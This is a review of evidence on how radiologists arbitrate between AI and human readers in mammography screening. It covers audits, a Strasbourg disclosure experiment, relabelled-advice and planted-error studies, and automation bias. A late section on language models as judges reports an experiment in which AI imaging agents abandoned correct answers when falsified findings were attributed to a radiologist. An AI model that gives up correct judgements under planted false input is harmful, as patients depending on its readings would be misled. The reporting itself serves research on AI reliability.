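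In the study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, the third reader's decisions had no consequences for the women, because the programme had already recalled all of them. Radiologists might be more cautious about dismissing a flag if it meant the woman would not be recalled.

### How often arbitrators overrule a colleague

Audits of real arbitration show that arbitrators dismiss most flags raised by only one reader. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, counted 5,635 arbitrations in the Coventry area, 27% of which led to a recall. In Northern Ireland, Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, found that consensus meetings recalled 38% of 815 women with discordant readings. Figures collected by Hackney and colleagues show that Norwegian consensus meetings recalled about a third of 54,447 discordant cases, although even a score of "probably benign" sent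 a case to discussion there.

The dismissal rate also depends on which reader raised the flag. Gilchrist (2004), in *The value of arbitration in a breast screening programme*, audited 761 arbitrated cases and found that arbitrators had overruled 80% of the first reader's flags but only 57% of the second reader's. Ramanujam, Pervez and colleagues (2025) reported nearly the same pattern in a conference poster from London, where arbitrators overruled 48 of 59 flags from first readers (81%) and 55 of 105 from second readers (52%).

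There are good reasons for this difference, though it could look like a bias in favour of second readers. Second readers in the English data were more accurate than first readers, perhaps because senior staff more often read second. In services without blinding, a second reader may also have seen the first opinion. In that case, when a first reader's flag reaches arbitration, a colleague has already seen it and disagreed, whereas a second reader who flags a case does so knowing that the first reader cleared it. An unbiased arbitrator would therefore give the second reader's flag more weight. The audits do not show whether arbitrators gave it too much weight.

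Follow-up of the women sent home is patchier. Williams, Deane and colleagues, in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021* (2021), traced 829 cases that arbitrators at one English unit had returned to routine screening. Thirteen women (1.6%) later had cancer in the same breast, 11 of them diagnosed at the next screening round. On review, only one of those 11 had even minimal signs on the earlier images, and the unit concluded that arbitration had been right in the vast majority of cases.

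Different arbitrators can reach very different decisions about the same women. Wharton, Taylor and Cooke (2013), in *Arbitration of round masses*, gave 36 anonymised cases to six pairs of arbitrators at a centre in Guildford. The most cautious pair recalled 81% of the women and the least cautious 39%. All six pairs agreed on only a third of the cases. The sample was small and limited to one type of finding, but differences this large could easily hide a bias for or against the AI if different arbitrators handled the AI's flags and the human readers' flags.

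### Seniority

Readers may be swayed by who gave an opinion as well as by what it was. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) examined 83,265 cases from north-east Scotland, where second readers could look up the first reader's opinion and name. Agreement was higher when the first reader was the more experienced of the two, and lower when the second reader was. Of the ten readers whom the researchers could test, four agreed with the same partners to a significantly different extent depending on who read first.

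This is indirect evidence of deference to experience, because the records did not show whether the second reader had looked at the first opinion. De Vries and colleagues also did not detect any harm, as pairs who agreed more often had similar recall and cancer detection rates to pairs who agreed less. But there were only 81 pairs, some of whom had read few cases together, and the data did not include interval cancers. A junior reader who follows a more accurate senior colleague may also be making a sensible choice, but the programme is then paying for a second reading that is not fully independent of the first.

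Seniority could affect arbitration in a similar way. The arbitrator in the Scottish service sees the earlier assessments. In Denmark, according to *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, the arbitrator is usually one of the most experienced radiologists. The Danish arbitrator also sees both decisions and may have been one of the first two readers. In group discussions, one dominant person can outweigh the rest, and people may say what they think the others want to hear. Hackney and colleagues mention a Finnish study whose researchers prevented readers from discussing discordant cases so that nobody could overrule anyone else.

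There is less evidence on how much this changes decisions. Hackney's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Are there characteristics associated with higher performing breast units*, combined two national surveys with interviews and performance data from all 80 English screening units. Hackney concluded that seeing colleagues' opinions may bias both readers and arbitrators, but average recall rates did not differ between units with different arbitration arrangements. Unit averages could easily miss a bias that affects only a few cases per thousand. In *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, Hackney and co-workers recommended blinding the second reader and hiding the readers' names from arbitrators.

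### A fair comparison for an AI

Colleagues' opinions also sway human readers, so an arbitrator who is influenced by an AI's opinion is not necessarily showing a bias specific to AI. The bias is specific to AI only if the arbitrator would have treated the same opinion differently had it come from a colleague. Comparing blinded with unblinded readers cannot test this, because blinding hides the opinion as well as its source.

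Whether arbitrators seem biased against an AI also depends on which human colleague it is compared with. If arbitrators give more weight to senior radiologists than to junior ones, they could treat an AI worse than a senior radiologist and better than a junior one. The comparison also depends on reading order. An arbitrator who dismissed 70% of an AI's flags would seem sceptical compared with the 52–57% dismissed for human second readers in the two audits, but generous compared with the 80% for first readers.

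A fair comparison of AI and human flags also requires that the same number of people disagreed with each flag. In the study of AI as a third reader, consensus discussion dismissed 83% of the cases that only the AI had flagged, close to the dismissal rate for human first readers' flags in the London audit. But two radiologists had already cleared each of the women flagged only by the AI, while only one colleague had disagreed with each flag in London.

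Replacing an unblinded second reader with an AI also removes the opportunity to copy the first reader's opinion, so some disagreements that a human second reader would have avoided will now reach the arbitrator. In England this effect is probably small, since blinding raised the overall disagreement rate only from 3.37% to 3.57%. The effect could account for very little of the extra arbitration in the simulation by Sharma and colleagues. In most of the additional cases, the AI and the human reader would have reached different conclusions independently.

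## An experiment that hid or revealed whether the first reader was an AI

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a January 2026 paper from a team in Strasbourg, tested whether radiologists treat an opinion differently when they know its source. It appears to be the only experiment so far to randomise source disclosure for radiologists reviewing a real first reading. The radiologists were second readers rather than arbitrators, but they had the final say on whether to keep or overrule an opinion already on the screen.

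They made better decisions when they knew the source. It is much less clear that this had anything to do with AI in particular.

### Two random draws for every case

The researchers used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer (95 cancers in all). Five radiologists with one to 25 years of experience and Breast-SlimView, a commercial AI system, served as first readers and marked anything suspicious. Four other radiologists, with three to 18 years of experience, then acted as second readers. Each reviewed all 220 women's mammograms once and could keep the first reader's marks, remove them or add new ones. The researchers scored each breast separately, which gave 1,760 readings (220 women, two breasts, four second readers).

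For each woman on each second reader's list, a computer randomly chose whether the marks came from the AI or from one of the five radiologists. It also randomly and independently chose whether to tell the second reader the source. This produced four combinations of about 440 readings each. The researchers balanced both choices so that women with cancer and women with dense breasts were spread evenly.

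Breast-SlimView is designed to outline lesions, which could have revealed which marks came from the AI. The researchers therefore displayed every mark, human or AI, as a plain box centred on the finding.

Before they started, the second readers practised on ten cases and read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. Two of them had already used the system at work. So a second reader who learned that a mark came from the AI had some idea how far to trust it. Nobody told the readers what behaviour the researchers were looking for, or whether their decisions were right.

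### Final decisions after an AI or a radiologist

The researchers set the AI's operating point so it would catch about as many cancers as the average human first reader. At that setting, the AI raised far more false alarms.

| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Sensitivity of the final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
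| Specificity of the final decision | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| First reader's accuracy | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy of the final decision | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Agreement between the two readers | 80.3% | 92.8% |

Accuracy here is the share of breasts the reader classified correctly. The paper's abstract gives the AI's accuracy as 80.8%, but that figure matches the accuracy of the final decisions, which include a radiologist's corrections of some of the AI's mistakes.

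The final decision was right 5.7 times for every time it was wrong when a radiologist read first, and 4.2 times when the AI did. Dividing the second figure by the first gives roughly the odds ratio the researchers reported, 0.75 (plausible range 0.58 to 0.97). They call this the total effect of replacing a human first reader with the AI. It combines the AI's lower accuracy with any difference in how the second readers responded to the AI.

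To separate the two, the researchers fitted another model that held the first reader's correctness fixed, comparing wrong AI opinions with wrong radiologist opinions and right ones with right ones. The odds ratio was 2.14 (1.45 to 3.15), so for first opinions of the same correctness, the odds of ending with the right decision were about twice as high after an AI as after a radiologist. The researchers concluded that second readers scrutinised the AI more closely and corrected its errors more efficiently than a colleague's.

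When the AI read first, the second readers dismissed enough false alarms to raise specificity by eight percentage points, whereas they hardly changed it when a radiologist read first. But they also dismissed 13 flags on breasts that contained cancer, all of them from the AI.

These 13 dismissals were among roughly 184 readings of breasts with cancer in the half of the experiment where the AI read first, so they lowered sensitivity by about seven percentage points. Final sensitivity was 5.5 points lower when the AI read first than when a radiologist did. If the second readers had kept all 13 flags, sensitivity after the AI would have been about 92%, slightly higher than after a radiologist.

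A single odds ratio of 2.14 hides this because the model assumes that starting from an AI's opinion helps by the same factor whether that opinion is right or wrong, but the second readers seem to have overruled the AI more readily in both situations. Overruling the AI helped on average because the AI raised so many false alarms and only about a fifth of the readings involved a breast with cancer. The model also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, although a missed cancer does much more harm.

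The published numbers are also inconsistent. First-reader accuracies of 74.0% and 84.5% imply about 365 errors in 1,760 readings, but the paper's cross-tabulation of first and final decisions contains 446. The figures for final decisions are consistent, so the total effect is more reliable than the estimate of 2.14, which depends on whether the researchers coded the first reader as right or wrong.

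### Mistakes that are easier to spot

The comparison between AI and human first readers pools readings in which the source was visible with readings in which it was hidden. In about half of the readings that started with the AI, the second reader did not know that an AI had gone first. The odds ratio of 2.14 therefore cannot measure the effect of knowing the source. A simpler explanation for much of it might be that the AI's mistakes were easier to recognise.

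Two radiologists later reviewed the AI's marks to identify what had triggered them. All 33 marks on macrocalcifications (coarse, usually harmless calcium deposits) were false alarms. Another 23 marks enclosed only normal tissue. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about macrocalcifications, 46% of those about microcalcifications (finer deposits that can be a sign of cancer) and only 21% of those about masses.

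A radiologist would probably remove a box around a coarse calcium deposit no matter who had drawn it. If the human first readers' false alarms were more often masses, second readers would have found them harder to overrule. The review covered only the AI's marks, so it does not show whether the human readers' false alarms differed in this way.

Trials in two other specialties show how large a difference can arise when nobody knows the source. In He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, ten cardiologists reviewed 3,495 heart ultrasound examinations. Each came with an initial measurement of the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. An AI made this measurement in a randomly chosen half of the examinations, and a sonographer, who performs the scans, made it in the other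 half. The cardiologists changed 16.8% of the AI's measurements by more than five percentage points, compared with 27.2% of the sonographers'.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, did a similar study with brain scans of newborn babies. Senior radiologists, again without knowing which diagnoses came from the AI, revised 5.5% of the AI's diagnoses and 20.7% of those made by junior radiologists.

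In both trials the reviewers overruled the AI less often than they overruled people, the opposite of what happened in Strasbourg. They probably had good reason. The senior radiologists' final diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis almost equally often in the two groups (97.5% after the AI, 97.9% after a junior radiologist), so editing the AI's work less did little or no harm. In the heart trial, the final measurements were closer to an earlier cardiologist's independent assessment when the AI had gone first. Differences of 10 and 15 percentage points appeared in these trials without any label, so the Strasbourg readers may also have treated the AI differently for reasons other than the label.

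Neither trial can show how disclosing the source affects reviewers, because the researchers hid it from all of them. To check how well the blinding worked, the researchers in both trials asked reviewers to guess the source. The cardiologists guessed right 32.3% of the time and wrong 24.2%, and were otherwise unsure. The senior radiologists guessed right 26.8% of the time and wrong 24.9%. Bang's blinding index, a standard measure that is 0 when guesses are no better than chance and 1 when they are all correct, was below 0.1 in both trials.

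To hide whether the first reader was an AI, He and colleagues displayed annotations for only one heartbeat per recording. The heart AI could annotate every heartbeat, but a sonographer would normally have annotated only one.

The Strasbourg team did not report checking whether the second readers could guess which readings came from an AI. The boxes were identical in style, but the second readers could still see what had been marked, and a box around a harmless calcium deposit might well have made them suspect the AI. If they often guessed correctly when the source was hidden, the experiment would underestimate the effect of disclosing it.

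The cardiologists' guesses are also weak evidence about whether believing that an opinion came from an AI changes how people treat it. When they correctly guessed that a measurement came from the AI, they had changed it by 3.64 points on average. When they mistook an AI measurement for a sonographer's, they had changed it by 3.38 points. The belief seems to have made little difference. However, they guessed after finishing each examination, so having to correct a measurement a lot could have influenced the guess. When they were unsure, they had changed the AI's measurement by only 1.85 points, which fits that explanation because a measurement with nothing obviously wrong gives few hints about who made it.

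### What knowing the source changed

The Strasbourg team randomised disclosure, so the effect of disclosure is easier to interpret than the difference between AI and human first readers. The odds of a correct final decision were 1.42 times as high when the second reader knew whether the first reader was an AI (plausible range 1.14 to 1.78). Given an overall accuracy of 82.9%, that is a rise from roughly 80% to 85%. After adjusting for whether the first reader was correct, the odds were 1.58 times as high (1.17 to 2.14).

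Both estimates cover all the readings, including those in which the second reader learned that a radiologist had gone first. The researchers' models contain one term for an AI first reader and another for disclosure, but no interaction term to show whether disclosure had a different effect when the first reader was an AI. Very different patterns therefore remain possible. The accuracies in this table are invented, but each row roughly reproduces the published averages.

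| | Radiologist first, source hidden | Radiologist first, source revealed | AI first, source hidden | AI first, source revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels help equally | 82.5% | 87.5% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| Only the AI label helps | 85% | 85% | 76% | 86% |
| Only the human label helps | 80% | 90% | 81% | 81% |

In every row, final accuracy averages 85% after a radiologist and 81% after the AI, and disclosure raises the overall average by five points. But in the bottom row, learning that an opinion came from an AI does not change accuracy.

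The researchers also reported a correction rate, defined as the proportion of cases in which the second reader corrected an error by the first. It rose from 13.6% when the source was hidden to 19.1% when it was visible. This rate cannot be the share of errors that second readers corrected. According to the cross-tabulation, they corrected 213 of 446 errors, or 48%, and two halves with rates of 13.6% and 19.1% could not average 48%.

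The percentages are probably shares of all the readings that started with the AI, about 440 with the source hidden and 440 with it visible, whether or not the AI had made a mistake. Comparing 60 corrections in 440 readings with 84 in 440 gives both published percentages and exactly the reported Z value of 2.19, which compares the difference with the variation expected from chance. This would also fit the abstract, which describes the rise as an effect of disclosing that the first reader was an AI.

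But the results section describes it as an effect of knowing whether the first reader was AI or human. Another group is also the right size: four second readers each examined 220 women, half of them with the source hidden, which makes 440 examinations in each half if both breasts count as one examination. If the correction rate comes from this group, it would combine AI and human first readers and would not measure anything specific to AI.

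If the abstract is right, knowing that the AI had gone first led to 24 more corrections in 440 readings, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. Final accuracy after the AI would have risen by no more than that, unless the second readers also became less likely to overrule the AI wrongly. A gain of about five points matches the top row of the table, in which the human label helps just as much. The uncertainty is large, and the simple test understates it by treating readings by the same four people of the same 220 women as independent. Still, on the most natural interpretation, the published figures give no reason to think that the AI label had a special effect.

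It would make sense if both labels helped the second reader. Based on the first readers' accuracy, a flag from the AI multiplied the odds of cancer by about three, and a flag from a radiologist by about five. A second reader who knew the source could be right more often in both cases by giving the AI's flag less weight and the radiologist's flag more. That would be good judgement rather than unwarranted discounting, at least if the readers did not adjust too much.

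The 13 dismissed cancers are the best available evidence on whether readers were more likely to dismiss a correct flag when they knew it came from the AI. The second reader knew the source in seven of the dismissals and did not in the other six. This shows no sign of such an effect, but 13 cases are far too few to rule it out. Disclosure could have cut these dismissals to a third or multiplied them by four.

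The numbers are also too small to distinguish careful scrutiny from general distrust. If corrections of the AI rose from 60 to 84, that was a 40% increase. Readers who overruled the AI 40% more often, whether it was right or wrong, would have dismissed eight or nine correct flags instead of six. The readers in the experiment dismissed seven, which is compatible with both that increase and no change.

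When the source was hidden, the second readers still dismissed six correct flags from the AI and none from a radiologist. Something about the marks or the cancers must have led them to do this, unless they had guessed the source. The cancers that second readers missed were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, compared with an average of about 16 mm for all the cancers in the study. In one published example, the AI correctly marked a cancer in the right breast but wrongly marked something in the left, and the second reader dismissed the correct mark. An obvious mistake on one side may make a correct mark on the other less convincing, whoever made it. The researchers also suggest that readers tired of false alarms, or that some boxes were too large or too small to draw attention to the lesion.

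### How far this applies to arbitration

A second reader in Strasbourg saw one earlier opinion, while an arbitrator sees two that conflict. To remove an AI's mark, the second reader only had to trust their own view of the images. An arbitrator who dismisses an AI's flag also sides with a colleague who cleared the woman, and one who accepts it overrules that colleague. The experiment could not measure whether readers would rather agree with a person than with a machine, because no reader had to choose between the two. It also did not single out cases on which two readers disagreed, which tend to be the difficult ones.

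The mix of cases also matters. About a fifth of the breasts in the experiment had cancer, so 44% of the AI's flags were correct. At a cancer rate of 0.6%, which the researchers used to represent ordinary screening, under 2% of the same system's flags would be correct. Radiologists who know that nearly every flag is a false alarm may dismiss flags much more freely than these readers did, and would usually be right to. The researchers argue that comparisons between the four combinations remain fair because the high share of cancers affected all four equally, even if the absolute rates do not carry over. That is reasonable for the direction of an effect, but its size could still depend on how much cancer the readers expect to find.

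Other conditions also differed from those in a screening service. The second readers had no earlier mammograms to compare. After adjusting to the 0.6% rate, the researchers estimated that the readers would have recalled 16.8% of women when a radiologist read first and 20.8% when the AI did. The English centres in the blinding study recalled about 4%. All the images came from one hospital, and there were only four second readers, so one person's habits could have affected the results considerably.

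One author works for Hera-MI, which makes Breast-SlimView. The main result, lower accuracy when the AI read first, is unfavourable to the product. The more favourable claim, that radiologists are especially good at catching this AI's errors, depends on the model that holds the first reader's correctness fixed. The published counts for that part of the analysis are inconsistent.

Experiments that label identical advice as coming from an AI or a human isolate the label's effect better than the Strasbourg design did, though they too usually present one opinion at a time.

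## Experiments with relabelled or deliberately wrong advice

The AI's marks in the Strasbourg experiment may have differed from the radiologists' marks, so the second readers could have had good reasons to treat them differently. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same advice but telling some people it came from an AI and others it came from a person. Apart from chance, any difference in how people respond then comes from the label. In other experiments, researchers attribute all the advice to an AI but make some of it wrong, which shows how often radiologists follow the wrong advice.

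### Physicians and the same advice under two labels

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from their chest X-rays. Each case came with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the rest that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They said both sources performed as well as experts in the field.

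The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they believed it came from the AI, while the other physicians' ratings showed no clear difference. The accuracy of the advice affected diagnoses far more than the label, which had no clear effect in either group. Both groups did roughly 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong.

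Arbitrators' stated opinions of AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they treat its flags. But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because each radiologist saw only two pieces of wrong advice. In the researchers' model, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.4 times as high under one label as under the other, with an uncertainty range from no difference to more than double.

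Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, repeated the comparison with 222 physicians, using only correct advice. This time the ratings under the two labels differed by only 0.03 points in the detailed results, although the abstract reports higher ratings for AI advice. Diagnoses were about 3% more accurate under the AI label among radiologists and 4% among the other physicians. Neither difference was clear on its own, but in a model that combined the two groups, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about twice as high under the AI label when the X-ray carried no annotation.

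The same model implies that the advantage shrank to about 1.2 times when an annotation showed where to look. Arbitrators usually see the AI's marks on the images, so the smaller figure is probably more relevant, although the difference could be chance. All the advice was correct, so accepting it more readily always led to better diagnoses, but it would have done harm if the advice had been wrong.

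A smaller test reversed the 2021 experiment by putting a human label on an AI's advice. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, showed 37 dermatologists photographs of skin lesions and asked whether they would take a biopsy. The dermatologists answered, saw an AI model's recommendation labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, and answered again. They changed their answers 29.7% of the time under the AI label and 29.8% under the human label, and their accuracy rose by about six percentage points under both. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to use the advice.

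The human adviser in that test was anonymous. Vodrahalli and colleagues point out that in practice doctors usually get advice from colleagues they know and trust. The same limitation applies to arbitration, where the human opinion may come from an experienced colleague the arbitrator knows.

### Laypeople and algorithms

Experiments with laypeople have found larger effects, often in the AI's favour. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. This held for numerical estimates about an image, and even for predictions of how popular a song would be or whether two people would be attracted to each other. The preference persisted whether people saw human and algorithmic advice together or separately.

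Logg and colleagues found that people favoured the algorithm less when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another adviser's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The physicians in the chest X-ray experiments and the dermatologists showed little sign of such harmful discounting. The experts, tasks and descriptions of the adviser all varied between the studies, so it is hard to say why the results differed.

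Laypeople in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues did not always favour the AI. The researchers recruited more than 1,100 people online for a series of experiments. The table gives the results of the first four. Participants marked their answer on a slider between two options, received advice and could then move the slider. Both groups received advice prepared in the same way from earlier participants' answers, and were told its source was 80% accurate.

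| Task | Used the advice, human label | Used the advice, AI label | Expected to do better at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| Recognising a city | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Guessing a person's income | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |
| Detecting sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | Humans |

People used the advice more often when it came from the source they expected to be good at the task. Once they decided to use it, they moved the slider by similar amounts under either label. Vodrahalli and colleagues concluded that people first decide whether to use advice and then how far to follow it, and that the source affects only the first decision. The second stage matters less in arbitration because the arbitrator must either recall a woman or not. If arbitrators behave similarly, a label that makes them more likely to ignore an opinion could reverse the outcome.

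People may also be harder on an algorithm's mistakes. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021), 1,500 people estimated the number of people in photographs. They were told that the advice they received came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. In the first experiment, this share was about 11 percentage points higher when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and the gap widened by nearly another four points on difficult photographs.

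In a later experiment, half of the advice was twice the correct number. People moved towards this bad advice less than towards good advice. The difference was about 11 points when they thought the advice came from the crowd and more than 14 when they thought it came from the algorithm. An AI with a low operating point sends arbitrators many harmless findings, so they will see many of its mistakes. But Bogert and colleagues measured the response to the bad advice itself. Rejecting an algorithm's bad advice more readily is useful, unless people then distrust its good advice too.

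Comparing ratings under two labels also does not show which label changed them. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 people judge the logic of news comments, including a group who saw no label. Comments with faulty reasoning scored 3.35 out of 5 when readers believed a person had written them, 2.53 when they believed an AI had, and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same in every group.

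So readers were lenient towards people, and only when the reasoning was poor, rather than suspicious of the AI. An arbitrator with similar leniency would accept a colleague's weak flags too readily but treat the AI's flags correctly. Comparing only the two sources would then wrongly suggest that the arbitrator was discounting the AI. Judging an argument's logic is very different from reading a mammogram, but the unlabelled group is useful, and most label experiments lack one.

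### Conflicting recommendations side by side

*When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?* (Pal, Chua and Banerjee, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the arbitrator's situation. The 804 participants saw two recommendations about the same stock, one from an investment algorithm and one from a group of analysts. In half of the cases the algorithm recommended buying and the analysts recommended selling, and in the other half these were reversed. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how much they intended to follow each source.

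The average was slightly higher for the algorithm (3.98) than for the analysts (3.73). Individual attitudes made a much larger difference. People who liked algorithms gave the algorithm's recommendation 4.71, compared with 2.98 among those who did not. People who viewed human experts favourably gave the analysts' recommendation 4.42, compared with 2.99 among the rest.

Pal and colleagues measured these attitudes instead of assigning them, and did so after participants had seen the recommendations. Some of the questions also nearly repeated each other. Someone who agrees that using an algorithm to make investment decisions is a good idea will probably also say they would like to follow one.

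In the ratings, people who were more willing to follow the algorithm were also more willing to follow the analysts (a correlation of 0.37), even though nobody can sensibly act on both a "buy" and a "sell" for the same stock. The ratings therefore partly measured a general willingness to take advice, whereas arbitrators cannot agree with both readers. The stock experiment also had no correct answer against which to judge a choice. Still, it suggests that people keep their existing preference for humans or algorithms when the two disagree. If so, the treatment of an AI's flag could depend on who is arbitrating.

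### Deliberately wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment with planted errors is by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. With each mammogram, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

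*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, the share of mammograms that radiologists categorised correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% in the least experienced group and from 81.3% to 24.8% in the middle group. It fell from 82.3% to 45.5% in the very experienced group, but that group had only five radiologists. The review notes that no real AI was involved, although the radiologists believed they were responding to a new AI product.

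A Milan study led by Filippo Pesapane, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, found little sign that radiologists resist wrong AI advice better if they record their own opinion first. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step. The radiologists followed the altered suggestion in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct answer for it in 33.9% when they had already read the case themselves. The most experienced radiologists went wrong less often than the least experienced, but still in more than a quarter of cases.

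These percentages cover only the cases where the advice was wrong. Anyone who relies on an adviser will do badly in those cases, even if relying on the adviser is sensible overall, so a measure of deference would also have to count the gains when the AI is right. In Milan, accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% when the radiologists saw its suggestions and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. RSNA (2025) likewise announced a study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer.

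The planted errors were also unusually common. After ten correct suggestions, the radiologists in the Cologne experiment had reason to expect a reliable system, and nobody warned them that nearly a third of the remaining suggestions would be wrong. AuntMinnieEurope notes that the Milan error rate was far higher than a deployed system's would be.

### Marks and missing marks

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real mistakes by a commercial AI system from Lunit instead of inventing them. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with the AI's marks. Cameras tracked their eyes in both rounds. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women on whose images it had marked something.

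| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity for the 14 healthy women the AI marked | 21% | 39% |

Readers working unaided found most of the cancers that the AI missed, but with the AI they found fewer than half. In cases where the AI raised a false alarm, they did better with it than without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, cites an editorial in which the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser pointed out this contrast. Experienced readers handled the false alarms well but showed automation bias when the AI failed to mark a cancer. The editorial compared two kinds of AI error, so it does not show that experienced readers resist false alarms better than novices do.

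The asymmetry makes sense because a reader can look at a mark and see that it surrounds something harmless, but has nothing to check when a mark is missing. To find a cancer the AI missed, the reader has to keep searching an image that the AI has apparently cleared. The eye-tracking data offer some support for this explanation, since readers paused on the images slightly less often when the AI had missed the cancer (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI). But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why they missed nearly half the cancers they had found unaided. Some readers may have seen the cancer both times but decided not to flag it when the AI had not marked it.

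Another possibility is that the readers flagged fewer cases of every kind in the second round. They flagged fewer of the missed cancers but also fewer of the healthy women, with the median false-alarm rate falling from 79% to 61%. Everyone read without AI first, so any general change between the rounds would look like an effect of the AI and might explain part of both results.

Another strange result is that readers were less likely to flag healthy women when the AI had marked their mammograms. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* may explain why. On one normal mammogram, the AI displayed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A score of 35 may have reassured them much as a missing mark would. If so, the readers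 were agreeing with the AI's low scores rather than resisting its false alarms. An arbitrator who sees only that the AI flagged the case would not get that reassurance.

The choice of cases also makes the result harder to interpret. The AI marked 26 of the 40 women with cancer (65%) and 14 of the 20 without it (70%), so its marks were useless as a guide to who had cancer in this test set. In ordinary screening, a missing mark is good evidence that a woman is healthy, and readers who reasonably treated it that way in the experiment would have missed cancers. The fall from 71% to 39% therefore overstates how much unwarranted trust the readers placed in the AI, although it does show that relying on the AI can lead readers to miss the cancers it misses.

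### Language models as judges

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with language models as the judges. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions with two conflicting answers, supposedly from a human and from another language model. The models seldom changed the answers they had given without advice. When they did, 81–95% of the changes were towards the human's answer if the human was described as a "domain expert", but most were towards the other model's if the human was described as a friend. The label "expert" therefore mattered more than the label "human". Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested AI agents, which are models that can use other software, on 20 questions about medical images. The highest-tier model dropped a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases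 when a false finding was attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from an image-analysis tool. The label may not explain the difference, because the radiologist's finding arrived as a sentence in the conversation and the tool's as data that the agent had to request. Other results are mixed. The three models that Nahar and colleagues tested judged faulty arguments much the same whatever the label. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), older models expressed more trust in human experts but bet on the algorithm more often.

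### From one adviser to two

Most participants in these experiments weighed one outside opinion against their own judgement. An arbitrator has two conflicting outside opinions and has not yet given their own. If radiologists tend to agree with whatever advice they see, as Gaube and colleagues found in 2021, the two opinions should influence an arbitrator in opposite directions, and much of the effect should cancel out. The Cologne figures are therefore not a reliable forecast of how often arbitrators will follow a wrong AI opinion. Bias at arbitration depends on whether the AI influences the arbitrator more or less than a colleague does, and the experiments that gave physicians the same advice under two labels found little consistent difference.

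A drawback of the 2021 experiment is that each physician received advice from only one source. Gaube and colleagues chose this design because people who saw both might deliberately adjust their ratings to fit their attitudes to AI. Arbitrators, who do see both, could do the same. Laypeople who saw both kinds of advice still preferred algorithms, though in the photograph experiments the preference was somewhat weaker when the source varied from question to question (7 points instead of 11).

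The results of Logg and colleagues make it hard to predict which source an arbitrator would favour. Laypeople preferred an algorithm's estimate to another person's, a choice that resembles arbitration. But arbitrators are experts, and experts relied on algorithms less. None of these experiments had experts choose between a human's opinion and an AI's.

An arbitrator with no stated opinion to defend could be more open to both readers. In experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people who were confident in their first answer were less likely to change it. But the Milan radiologists were almost as easy to mislead after reading the case themselves as before, so a prior opinion may not offer much protection against wrong advice.

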